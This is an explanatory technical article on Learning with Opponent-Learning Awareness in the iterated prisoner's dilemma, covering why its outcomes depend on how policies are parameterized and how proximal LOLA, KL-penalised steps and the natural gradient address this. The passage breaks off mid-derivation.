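# Why LOLA depends on how policies are parameterized, and what proximal LOLA (POLA) changes

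## What does LOLA do, and what is a policy parameterization?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a method for training an agent that shares its environment with another learning agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward, and treats everything outside itself as a fixed environment. A LOLA agent instead calculates how its behaviour affects the other agent's next learning step, and adjusts its behaviour so that this step raises its own reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and showed that two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate in a game where ordinary learners end up defecting against each other.

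An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action probabilities in each situation, and a computer can encode the same policy in many different sets of numbers. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that two agents with the same policy but different encodings can come out of LOLA training with different policies, one cooperating and the other permanently defecting. Zhao and colleagues proposed a variant, proximal LOLA (POLA), that aims to make the update depend only on the policy.

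Opponent shaping is any method that chooses an agent's updates for their effect on how another agent will learn. The term "opponent" is a convention, and the two agents may have much to gain from cooperating.

### The game

Most of the argument about LOLA uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which Zhao and colleagues set up as a contribution game. In each round, two agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of *f*, and the two agents split it evenly whether or not they contributed. With *c* cooperators, each agent receives *c·f*/2, minus 1 if it cooperated.

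The game is a dilemma when *f* lies between 1 and 2. A cooperator gets back only *f*/2 of the unit it paid, which is less than 1, so defecting always earns more in the round at hand. But two cooperators earn *f* − 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. At *f* = 4/3 the payoffs to an agent are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Agent defects** | 2/3 | 0 |

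Multiplying every entry by 3 and subtracting 2 gives −1, −3, 0 and −2, the payoffs in the original LOLA experiments. This rescaling is harmless because multiplying rewards has the same effect as a larger learning rate, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. Results in the literature use both scales, so full mutual cooperation is reported as either 1/3 or −1 per round, and full mutual defection as either 0 or −2.

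The agents play repeated rounds, and a discount factor γ weights a reward *t* rounds ahead by γ^*t*. Foerster and colleagues used γ = 0.96, which is equivalent to a 4% chance that the game stops after each round.

### Policies with one step of memory

In the simplest version, an agent remembers only the previous round. It can be in one of five states: DD (both defected), DC (it defected and the other cooperated), CD (it cooperated and the other defected), CC (both cooperated), and the start of the game. The probabilities of cooperating in each of these states completely specify its policy.

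Given two such policies, the expected return has an exact formula. The two starting probabilities fix the odds of the four possible outcomes of round one; write these as a vector *p*₀. Each outcome then fixes the odds for the following round. If, after some outcome, agent 1 cooperates with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, the next round is mutual cooperation with probability 0.18, lone cooperation by agent 1 with 0.72, lone cooperation by agent 2 with 0.02, and mutual defection with 0.08. Four rows of this kind make up a transition matrix *P*. With *R*¹ for the four payoffs to agent 1, its loss, which is simply its return with the sign flipped, is

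$$L^1 = -\,p_0^{T}\,(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R^1 .$$

The inverse matrix equals the infinite sum *I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …, which adds up the discounted visits to each outcome. The calculation uses no simulated play, so the loss and its derivatives have no sampling noise, and noisy estimates can't explain LOLA's failures in this setting.

The most important of these policies is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Its five probabilities are 0 in DD, 1 in DC, 0 in CD, 1 in CC and 1 at the start. With *f* = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, an agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns 1/3 per round, or about 8.3 in discounted total, while an agent that always defects earns 2/3 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 1/3 immediately but loses 2/3 in the next round, when the tit-for-tat player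 retaliates. Discounted, that loss is 0.64, almost twice the gain. An unconditional cooperator gives the other agent no such reason to cooperate, since defecting against it earns an extra 1/3 in every round. Zhao and colleagues therefore look for reciprocity, meaning cooperation if and only if the other agent cooperates, and do not count unconditional cooperation as a success.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies policies that respond only to the other agent's last move. It measures an agent's degree of reciprocity as its probability of cooperating after the other cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the other defects. Tit-for-tat scores 1, while always cooperating, always defecting and flipping a coin all score 0. An agent gains by cooperating more only if the other agent's score exceeds the cost of cooperating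 divided by the benefit it gives the other agent. In the contribution game, the cost is 1 − *f*/2 and the benefit is *f*/2, so the threshold is 2/*f* − 1. It falls as *f* rises, from about 0.82 at *f* = 1.1 to 0.5 at *f* = 4/3 and 0.25 at *f* = 1.6. These values assume undiscounted long-run payoffs, as in the paper; discounting at 0.96 raises the threshold at *f* = 4/3 to about 0.52.

### Why naive learners defect

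A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agent as fixed. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, a LessWrong essay, describes the other agent as "basically a natural phenomenon" to the naive learner, which tries to learn about it but not to influence it.

The threshold explains why two such learners end up defecting. Policies usually start out close to random, with a probability of cooperating near 0.5 in every state, so both degrees of reciprocity are near 0. Cooperating more would then lower an agent's own return without getting more cooperation back, so each agent's gradient points towards defection in all five states. Both agents move towards defection without becoming more reciprocal. Once both defect almost always, an agent that cooperates alone only loses by it, so both keep defecting.

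This result is about gradient learners that start near random, and it doesn't extend much further. Zhao and colleagues note that naive learning finds tit-for-tat when the starting policies are close enough to it. Independent learners that keep running estimates of how much each action is worth can also learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) contains a proof that they converge to a cooperative policy known as Pavlov (cooperate if both agents made the same choice last time, otherwise defect) when their initial estimates are optimistic enough. But in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, an isolated pair of gradient learners still ended in mutual defection even with random noise.

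### The LOLA update

Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that encode the two agents' policies. A naive agent 1 lowers *L*¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent lowers its loss after an imagined naive step by the other agent:

$$L^1\big(\theta^1,\;\theta^2-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big),$$

where η is the size of the imagined step. In practice agent 1 makes a copy of θ², moves the copy one gradient step down agent 2's loss, evaluates its own loss against the moved copy, and differentiates the result with respect to θ¹. It then takes one gradient step of its own and throws the copy away.

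What separates this from merely predicting the other agent's next move is that θ¹ appears in the formula twice, once directly and once inside agent 2's gradient. LOLA differentiates through both. With θ̂² for the moved copy, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}L^1(\theta^1,\hat\theta^2)\;-\;\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big]\,\nabla_{\theta^2}L^1(\theta^1,\hat\theta^2).$$

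The first term is what a naive learner would compute against the moved copy, and the second is the shaping term. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, explains the second term with two agents, Alice and Bob. One factor measures how Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy, and the other measures how Alice's return depends on Bob's policy. Their product measures how Alice can change Bob's step to her advantage.

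The 2017 version by Foerster and colleagues differs slightly because it replaces the loss after the imagined step with a linear approximation around the current θ², with both terms evaluated at that value. Zhao and colleagues use the direct form above because in their experience it gives better and more consistent results, and POLA builds on that form.

To see why this rewards retaliation, suppose agent 2 flips a coin in every state, and compare two policies for agent 1. Under the first, agent 1 also flips a coin. Under the second, it cooperates with probability 0.8 after agent 2 cooperates and 0.2 after agent 2 defects. Against a coin-flipper, both policies cooperate in half of all rounds and earn the same, so a naive learner has no reason to prefer either. But they affect agent 2's gradient very differently. Agent 2 loses 1/3 for each extra act of cooperation under either policy, but only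 under the second does it get anything back, namely 0.96 × 0.6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.38 a round later. Under the second policy, agent 2's next naive step is therefore towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1.

The shaping term affects the update well before the threshold. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, agent 2 still has a net loss from cooperating, but the loss has shrunk from 0.33 to about 0.21. The imagined step therefore moves less far towards defection, and agent 1's loss after the step is lower. From near-random policies, the shaping term pushes towards reciprocity while the first term pushes towards plain defection, and the size of η determines which is stronger. Zhao and colleagues report that with a large enough η, LOLA on a table of probabilities always moves towards the policy of cooperating if and only if the other agent last cooperated.

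This explains retaliation but not yet mutual cooperation, because the best way to shape a naive learner is unfair to it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that agents trained only against naive learners develop extortion, a conditional policy that pushes the other side into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such agents then trained against each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. They argue that LOLA combines the pressures of both kinds of opponent because the naive learner it imagines starts from the other LOLA agent's actual parameters and, after one small step, still behaves much like that agent. When they tested this by lengthening the look-ahead to many steps, the imagined learner drifted far from the real opponent, and both LOLA agents tried to extort each other and earned little. I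 find this the most convincing explanation available, though the evidence comes from the same small game.

### What LOLA learned in 2018

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues reported results from 50 training runs with exact gradients. Mutual cooperation earns −1 per round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. They also scored how often agents played tit-for-tat, which was 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The returns are the better guide to cooperation, because naive pairs would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of them had settled into mutual cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got similar returns, −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

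The policies that Zhao and colleagues recorded at *f* = 4/3 show the contrast state by state. The figures are probabilities of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs and both agents:

| State (own action first) | Tit-for-tat | Naive learners | LOLA, plain table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DC | 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| CD | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| CC | 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Start | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

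LOLA's column matches tit-for-tat to two decimals. The 0.19 in the naive column remains because, once both agents defect nearly all the time, mutual cooperation hardly ever occurs, so the gradient for that state shrinks to almost zero.

### Three ways to store one policy

The words "plain table" in that last column matter because gradient descent acts on θ, a vector of unrestricted numbers, rather than directly on probabilities. The parameterization is the function that turns θ into a policy.

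The plain table holds one number per state, the logit, or logarithm of the odds of cooperating. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns a logit *x* into a probability, so logits of 0, 2 and −2 become probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.12. Changing one entry changes the behaviour in one state and does not affect the other four.

Zhao and colleagues also built a mixed table. It too has five numbers, but a fixed matrix *Q* combines them before the sigmoid applies. The logit for CD, the state in which the other agent has just defected on a cooperator, is still that state's own entry. Every other logit is its own entry minus twice the CD entry. Because *Q* is invertible, each policy in the plain table has exactly one counterpart in the mixed table. Here is a soft version of tit-for-tat in both:

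| State | Probability of cooperating | Entry in plain table | Entry in mixed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.12 | −2 | −6 |
| DC | 0.88 | 2 | −2 |
| CD | 0.12 | −2 | −2 |
| CC | 0.88 | 2 | −2 |
| Start | 0.88 | 2 | −2 |

In the mixed table, a change to the CD entry alters all five probabilities at once.

The third option is a small neural network whose weights are θ and whose output gives the probability of cooperating. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the network receives six numbers, three for each agent, which mark whether that agent last defected, last cooperated or has yet to move. Parameters and policies no longer correspond one to one because, as Foerster and colleagues had already pointed out, one can permute a network's weights without changing what it does. Many different weight vectors can therefore give the same policy.

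The loss depends only on each agent's five probabilities. Three agents that store the same five probabilities in these three ways therefore behave identically and earn the same return against any opponent. LOLA nevertheless leads them to different policies. Zhao and colleagues found that, at *f* = 4/3 and with learning rates tuned for each case, the plain table learned tit-for-tat, while the mixed table ended in defection, as the networks often did.

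## Why can agents with identical policies learn differently under LOLA?

Gradient descent changes an agent's parameters, and how those parameters determine the policy affects how much the policy changes and in which states. This is true of every gradient learner, but it affects LOLA twice, because a LOLA agent takes its own gradient step and also predicts one by the other agent. The predicted step causes most of the problem, since it can change where learning ends as well as the path it takes.

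### From a step in parameters to a step in logits

An agent's five logits, one per state, form a vector *z*. Each loss depends on the parameters θ only through the logits, so logits are a fair way to compare agents that store their policies differently. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix whose entries ∂*z*ₛ/∂θⱼ measure how much the logit in state *s* changes when parameter *j* changes.

By the chain rule, the gradient in parameters is *J*ᵀ∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient in logits. A step with learning rate α therefore changes the parameters by −α*J*ᵀ∇*L*. A small parameter change Δθ in turn changes the logits by *J*Δθ. Together:

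$$\Delta z = -\alpha\,JJ^{T}\,\nabla_z L = -\alpha\,M\,\nabla_z L .$$

The matrix *M* = *JJ*ᵀ is the preconditioner. Its diagonal entries set how fast each logit responds to its own gradient, and its off-diagonal entries set how much the gradient in one state changes the logit in another. In the plain table every parameter is a logit, so *M* is the identity matrix and each logit responds only to its own gradient. If an agent instead stores each logit as *k* times a parameter, *M* is *k*² times the identity. One factor of *k* appears because the parameter's gradient is *k* times the logit's, and the other because each unit of change in the parameter moves the logit by *k* units. The formula is exact for tables, but for networks it holds only for small steps, because *J* changes as the weights move.

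Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the problem to an unstated assumption. Turning a gradient into a step requires a way to measure distance between parameter vectors, and gradient descent uses Euclidean distance for every parameterization. Converting the distance measure along with the parameters would leave the path unchanged (for small steps). Standard software converts only the gradient, so which policies count as close together depends on the parameterization.

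Rotating or reordering θ leaves *JJ*ᵀ unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a permutation of their hidden units will keep identical policies as they learn under LOLA. Stretching the parameters, or mixing them in ways other than rotation, can change *JJ*ᵀ and make agents that start with the same policy learn differently.

The plain table isn't neutral either, since the sigmoid is part of the parameterization. When updates are measured in probabilities instead of logits, the table's preconditioner is [*p*(1 − *p*)]², which is 1/16 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.99. An agent that is nearly certain of an action therefore changes its policy very slowly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) modified policy-gradient learning to skip the gradient step through the softmax, the many-action version of the sigmoid. The modified learners adapted faster to changing conditions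 in small card games, with both tables and networks. So the table on which LOLA finds tit-for-tat is one of many possible parameterizations, not a uniquely correct one.

### What changes for a naive learner

A naive learner comes to rest where its gradient is zero. If *M* is invertible, *M*∇*L* is zero only where ∇*L* is, so naive learners with different invertible parameterizations have the same resting points. Their paths differ, and so do their basins of attraction, the sets of starting policies that lead to each resting point.

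Unequal learning rates are the simplest case, since they amount to a different *k*² for each agent. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) found that unequal rates distort the learning paths and reshape the basins of attraction, and that in its examples this favoured the slower learner. Networks can change outcomes for naive learners too. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) compared plain policy gradient on tables and on networks, in games where a single function tracks every agent's incentives. The network version learned faster and reached better outcomes for the group.

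A resting point of learning can be stable, so that learners return to it after a small disturbance, or unstable, so that they drift away. At a Nash equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, showed that when each agent controls a single number, a stable Nash equilibrium stays stable at any learning rates. This guarantee fails when each agent controls several numbers. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) uses this effect to construct preconditioners that make an unwanted equilibrium unstable while leaving every equilibrium in place. This is possible in fewer cases when the preconditioner must act on each agent separately, as a policy parameterization does.

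For naive learners, then, the parameterization can influence which equilibrium they reach, but it can't create one or remove one.

### Two preconditioners in one update

Now take LOLA. Agent 1 imagines agent 2 taking a gradient step, and that step moves agent 2's logits through agent 2's preconditioner *M*₂. Agent 1 then takes its own step, which moves its logits through *M*₁. To first order in the step sizes, and writing ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients in the two agents' logits:

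$$\Delta z^1 \approx -\alpha\,M_1\left[\nabla_1 L^1 \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L^2}{\partial z^1\,\partial z^2}\,M_2\,\nabla_2 L^1\right].$$

The bracket contains the naive gradient and the shaping term, as before, but *M*₂ now appears between the two factors of the shaping term. *M*₂ determines how agent 2's gradient translates into a change in behaviour.

This is the version Foerster and colleagues used. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) keeps one more term, which arises because agent 1's own gradient also changes once agent 2 has moved. That term also contains *M*₂, so keeping it doesn't remove the dependence on parameterization.

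The two matrices have different effects because they appear in different places. *M*₁ multiplies the whole bracket. If it is invertible, it can change agent 1's path and reverse the movement of individual logits, but a small enough step still lowers the loss that agent 1 is computing, and the update is zero exactly where the bracket is zero. *M*₂ multiplies only the shaping term, so changing it alters the bracket itself by changing the weight of shaping relative to the agent's immediate interest.

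In an invented example with one logit per agent, agent 1's immediate interest pulls it towards defection with strength 1.0. The shaping term pulls it towards cooperation with strength 0.4 when agent 2 stores its logit directly. If agent 2 instead stores its logit as *k* times a parameter, *M*₂ = *k*² and the shaping pull becomes 0.4*k*².

| How agent 2 stores its logit | Pull to defection | Pull to cooperation | Net |
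|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 towards defection |
| *k* = 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 towards cooperation |

Agent 2 behaves the same in both rows, but agent 1 moves in opposite directions. The direction reverses when agent 2's *k* is about 1.58. Agent 1's own *k* would affect only the length of its step.

The same reversal occurs in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.5 in every state, with *f* = 4/3 and γ = 0.96. Each of the four states that can follow a round then receives six discounted visits. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1/3, and the derivative of the cooperation probability with respect to its logit is 1/4. The immediate pull on each of agent 1's four logits is therefore 6 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.5 towards defection. The shaping term at the same point is 0.48η*k*², towards cooperation in the two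 states where agent 2 has just cooperated and towards defection in the two where it has just defected.

With η = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the net pull is 0.26 towards defection after agent 2 cooperates and 0.74 towards defection after it defects. Agent 1 therefore learns to defect, though slightly less often after agent 2 cooperates. With the same η but *k* = 2, the net pull is 0.47 towards cooperation after agent 2 cooperates and 1.47 towards defection after it defects, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat.

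Tuning η can compensate for the opponent's parameterization if it scales all directions of policy change equally. Since η and *k*² appear as a product, an agent facing an opponent with *k* = 2 could divide its η by four and recover the original update, provided it knows the factor or can search for a good η. If the parameterization stretches some directions more than others, the scaling is described by a matrix, and no single value of η can cancel it.

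*M*₂ also moves the resting points. Letcher and colleagues had already shown that LOLA does not always preserve the resting points of naive learning, using a game about a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. The riders apply forces *x* and *y*, each measured in the direction that rider faces. Their losses are (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*, so each wants to pedal forwards, but both suffer when their forces oppose each other. Naive learners come to rest wherever *x* + *y* = 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to push less, and both end up worse off.

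It is easy to add a parameterization to this game. Let both riders store their force as *k* times a parameter. The bracket in the LOLA update is then zero where

$$2(x+y)-2 = 4\eta k^2 (x+y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x+y=\frac{1}{1-2\eta k^2}.$$

With η = 0.05, LOLA riders settle at a total force of 1.11 when *k* = 1 and 1.67 when *k* = 2, while naive learners settle at 1 whatever the value of *k*. If both riders push equally hard, each LOLA rider has a loss of 0.12 when *k* = 1 and 1.11 when *k* = 2, and each naive learner has a loss of 0.

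### The mixed table

Zhao and colleagues built their mixed table to show this sensitivity in the prisoner's dilemma. Its logits are *Q*θ, where the matrix *Q* subtracts twice the CD entry from each of the others:

$$Q = I - 2\,u\,e^{T}.$$

Here *e* is the vector with a 1 for CD and 0 for every other state, and *u* has a 0 for CD and 1 for every other state. Each agent has its own matrix, *Q*¹ or *Q*². With the states ordered DD, DC, CD, CC, start, and agent 1's action written first, the −2s are in the third column of *Q*¹ and the second column of *Q*². Each of these columns corresponds to the state in which that agent has just cooperated and the other has defected, so each matrix has the same form from its own agent's point of view. From here on, CD means that the agent being discussed cooperated and the other defected.

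The logits are linear in the table entries, so the Jacobian is simply *Q*, and agent 1's preconditioner is

$$M_1=Q^1(Q^1)^T=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&-2&4&4\\4&5&-2&4&4\\-2&-2&1&-2&-2\\4&4&-2&5&4\\4&4&-2&4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third column shows that a unit push on CD moves that logit by 1 and every other logit by 2 in the opposite direction. Trying to defect more after being exploited therefore makes the agent more cooperative in every other state, by twice as much. The first column shows that a unit push on DD moves that logit by 5, the DC, CC and start logits by 4 in the same direction, and the CD logit by 2 in the opposite direction. The logits for the four states other than CD move almost together.

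Consider what this does to the ordinary pull towards defection. For a coin-flipping agent the pull is 0.5 in four states and only 0.08 at the start, which occurs once per game. The table below gives the resulting changes in logits per unit of learning rate, from the naive gradient alone, next to the policy that LOLA actually reached with the mixed table at *f* = 1.33, averaged over 20 runs:

| State | Change in plain table | Change in mixed table | Probability of cooperating after LOLA, mixed table |
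|---|---|---|---|
| DD | −0.50 | −5.83 | 0.00 |
| DC | −0.50 | −5.83 | 0.00 |
| CD | −0.50 | +2.67 | 0.96 |
| CC | −0.50 | −5.83 | 0.00 |
| Start | −0.08 | −5.42 | 0.00 |

The learned policy has the pattern that *M*₁ produces from a plain push to defect. It looks bizarre because it cooperates only after being exploited (CD), with probability 0.96. But in actual play these agents defect in the first round and keep defecting, so they almost never reach CD. Cooperating there therefore barely lowers their return, and hardly any gradient remains to correct it.

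The eigenvalues of *M*₁, the factors by which the preconditioner scales different directions of policy change, help explain why the shaping term doesn't lead the agent to tit-for-tat. The largest is about 17.9, for a direction in which DD, DC, CC and the start move together and CD moves the other way about half as far. Three directions have an eigenvalue of 1, and in these the four tied states move apart from one another. The last, in which CD moves nearly alone, has an eigenvalue of only 0.056. Reaching tit-for-tat requires lowering DD while raising DC and CC, a change that *M*₁ doesn't amplify and that has to compete with the common movement, which *M*₁ makes about 18 times stronger.

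Results at a higher cooperation factor fit this account. At *f* = 1.6, where cooperation is more rewarding, the average probability of cooperating was 0.10 in DD, DC, CC and at the start, and 0.87 in CD. These averages would result if about one run in ten had ended at the opposite end of the stretched direction, with agents that cooperate everywhere except after CD. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the figures for each run. But DD rose by exactly as much as CC, which is hard to explain if agents in a few runs had learned tit-for-tat.

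The opponent's preconditioner has the same eigenvalues, which makes η hard to tune. On plain tables, two agents that each cooperate with probability 0.5 need η slightly above 1 before the first-order formula pulls agent 1 towards rewarding cooperation. At η = 1.1, the imagined step lowers a plain-table opponent's logits by 0.55 in most states, which takes its probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.37. The same η lowers most of a mixed-table opponent's logits by 6.4, and the probability falls to about 0.002. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so nothing agent 1 does has much effect on the imagined opponent's behaviour. A smaller η avoids the overshoot but also shrinks the movements that *M*₂ doesn't stretch. Zhao and colleagues adjusted both learning rates until the results stopped improving, and LOLA still didn't find tit-for-tat on the mixed table.

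This doesn't prove that LOLA must fail here, because the gradients change during training, and for some values of η the first step under the first-order formula points towards tit-for-tat in all five states. The experiment also gave both agents mixed tables, so it doesn't separate the effect of *M*₁ from that of *M*₂. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of *M*₂ in another experiment by changing only the table that each agent used for its model of the other, and LOLA again ended mostly in defection.

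### Why networks behave the same way

Neural networks produce preconditioners of the same general kind as the mixed table does, though nobody would choose that table for practical use. The off-diagonal entry of *M* for two states is the inner product of the gradients of their logits with respect to the weights. It is zero only if the gradients are perpendicular, which is rare in a network that uses the same weights in every state.

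The simplest case is a network with no hidden layer, in which the six input numbers feed straight into the logit. DD and DC both switch on the input for "this agent last defected", so they share a weight. The entry of *M* for that pair is 1, compared with 2 on the diagonal, so a push to defect in DD also moves DC half as far. Across the four states that follow a round, *M* multiplies a common movement by 4 and a reciprocal movement (up after the other agent cooperates, down after it defects) by 2. The pull towards defection is a common movement and the shaping pull is a reciprocal one, so the agent's own parameterization doubles the pull towards defection relative to the shaping pull. A larger η could offset a factor of two. With hidden layers, the couplings depend on the current weights and change throughout training.

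The same matrix appears in research on language models, where it is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses it to work out how a reward for one response changes the model's output on other prompts. The internal features for different inputs were strongly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, so part of each update pushes in the same direction whatever the input. The coupling arises in the same way as in five-state policies, although language models are very different from them.

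Unlike a table, one network architecture can represent the same policy with different weights, and these can have different Jacobians. Take a single hidden unit with incoming weight *v* and outgoing weight *w*, so that the logit is *wv* when the unit is active. Weights of 1 and 1 give a logit of 1, and so do weights of 4 and 1/4. The preconditioner is *v*² + *w*², which is 2 in the first case and about 16 in the second, so the same gradient moves the logit about eight times as far in the second network. Networks built from rectified linear units, a standard type of hidden unit, always allow this kind of rescaling.

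Zhao and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture and starting policy but different weights. They applied one LOLA update to each in the one-step-memory game at *f* = 1.33, with the same hyperparameters. After the update, the two networks' cooperation probabilities following DD, DC, CD and CC differed greatly. Only the weights differed at the start, which rules out most other explanations for the divergence. But the experiment covers one pair of networks and one update, so it doesn't show how large the divergence usually is.

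An agent that knows its own Jacobian can cancel *M*₁. Lee and colleagues do this in a learning rule that outputs a desired change in the log-odds for each state. To make that change in a network, they compute the weight update by inverting *JJ*ᵀ plus a small damping term, which keeps the matrix invertible. They repeat the calculation three times because *J* changes as the weights change. In LOLA, correcting an agent's own step this way would not change *M*₂.

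### Learning differently and representing differently

A network and a table might also learn different policies for the more ordinary reason that one can't represent what the other can. For example, the logits of the network without a hidden layer always satisfy DD + CC = DC + CD, because both sides add up the same four weights. This network can represent something very close to tit-for-tat, but no learning rule could get it to Pavlov, which needs high logits in DD and CC and low ones in DC and CD. Its preconditioner *M* multiplies movement in the Pavlov direction by 0, so *M* isn't invertible.

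LOLA's sensitivity to parameterization is separate from the question of which policies an agent can represent, and two of the experiments show this. The mixed table can represent every policy that the plain table can, including tit-for-tat. In the one-update demonstration, both sets of weights belong to the same architecture, so the same policies are available to both.

The comparison between plain tables and networks is harder to interpret because it changes both the set of policies and the preconditioner. Even so, a limit on which policies the networks can represent probably doesn't explain the difference. At *f* = 1.33, LOLA with networks ended with average cooperation probabilities of only 0.35 after DC and 0.41 after CC. At *f* = 1.6, those averages rose to 0.98 and 0.97, while cooperation after DD stayed at 0.15. The networks can therefore represent a largely reciprocal policy, but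 LOLA usually failed to learn one at the lower factor.

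## How can a learning step be defined by policies instead of parameters?

Two established methods make a single learner's step depend on its policy and not on how that policy is parameterized. A proximal update with a policy penalty achieves this exactly, but the agent has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The natural gradient replaces that problem with a formula, but the formula is generally exact only for infinitesimally small steps.

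### Gradient descent as a proximal step

A proximal operator takes the current point *v* and returns a new point that has a low loss but is still close to *v*. Zhao and colleagues start from the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{prox}(v)=\arg\min_x\left(f(x)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert x-v\rVert^2\right).$$

The smaller λ is, the more a given move costs. Now replace *f* with its linear approximation at *v*, which is *f*(*v*) + ∇*f*(*v*)ᵀ(*x* − *v*), and set the derivative to zero:

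$$\nabla f(v)+\frac{x-v}{\lambda}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=v-\lambda\nabla f(v).$$

This is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate λ, so gradient descent is a proximal update with a linearised loss and a penalty on the squared distance between parameter vectors.

To see what the penalty does, suppose an agent makes a single decision. It cooperates with probability *p* = sigmoid(*k*θ), and its loss is *p*. θ starts at 0, so *p* starts at 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is initially *k*/4, so a gradient step of size 1 changes the logit by −*k*²/4. The new probability is 0.438 if *k* = 1 and 0.095 if *k* = 3.

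The update still depends on the parameterization when it uses the exact loss instead of the linear approximation. The proximal update with the parameter penalty gives 0.439 for *k* = 1 and 0.195 for *k* = 3, because the agent with *k* = 3 needs to move θ only a third as far to make the same change in behaviour.

### Penalising distance between policies

The remedy is to penalise the change in the policy itself. A common measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For one decision with two actions it is

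$$D(p_0\,\|\,p)=p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p}+(1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}.$$

With a penalty weight of 1, the agent now minimises *p* + *D*(0.5 ‖ *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1-\frac{0.5}{p}+\frac{0.5}{1-p}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^2-2p+0.5=0,$$

and the root between 0 and 1 is *p* = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293. Neither θ nor *k* appears anywhere in the calculation, so the answer is the same however the agent stores *p*.

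The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and putting the new policy first would give 0.269 instead, again for every *k*. When there are several states, the agent also has to weight their divergences, either equally or by how often play visits each state. Both weightings depend only on policies, so both preserve the invariance, but weighting by visits puts almost no penalty on changes in states that play rarely reaches.

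The minimum is hard to find because a network has no closed-form solution, so in practice the agent takes repeated gradient steps on the loss plus the penalty. The penalty has zero slope at the starting policy, so the first step is an ordinary gradient step that depends on *k* as before, and the penalty only has an effect from the second step on. With steps of size 0.3 in the example, the agent with *k* = 3 reaches 0.293 after four steps, while the agent with *k* = 1 reaches only 0.434 and takes 50 steps to get to 0.295. An agent that stops after a fixed number of steps therefore gets only part of the invariance, and how much it gets depends on how close it is to the minimum.

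### The natural gradient

The natural gradient avoids the repeated steps by approximating the KL penalty near the current policy. For a small parameter change δ,

$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^TF\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^T\big].$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix. It averages over states and over the actions that the policy takes in them, and it measures how strongly each parameter change affects the policy. Minimising the linearised loss plus this quadratic penalty, with weight 1/α, gives the step

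$$\delta=-\alpha F^{-1}\nabla_\theta L.$$

As *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) puts it, this direction changes the objective most for a given KL distance between the old and new distributions.

The Fisher matrix cancels the Jacobian *J*, which converts parameter changes into logit changes. Let *F_z* be the Fisher matrix measured in logits. For a policy with two actions it is diagonal, and each entry is *p*(1 − *p*) times the weight of that state. By the chain rule, *F* = *J*ᵀ*F_z J*. If *J* is square and invertible, the change in logits is

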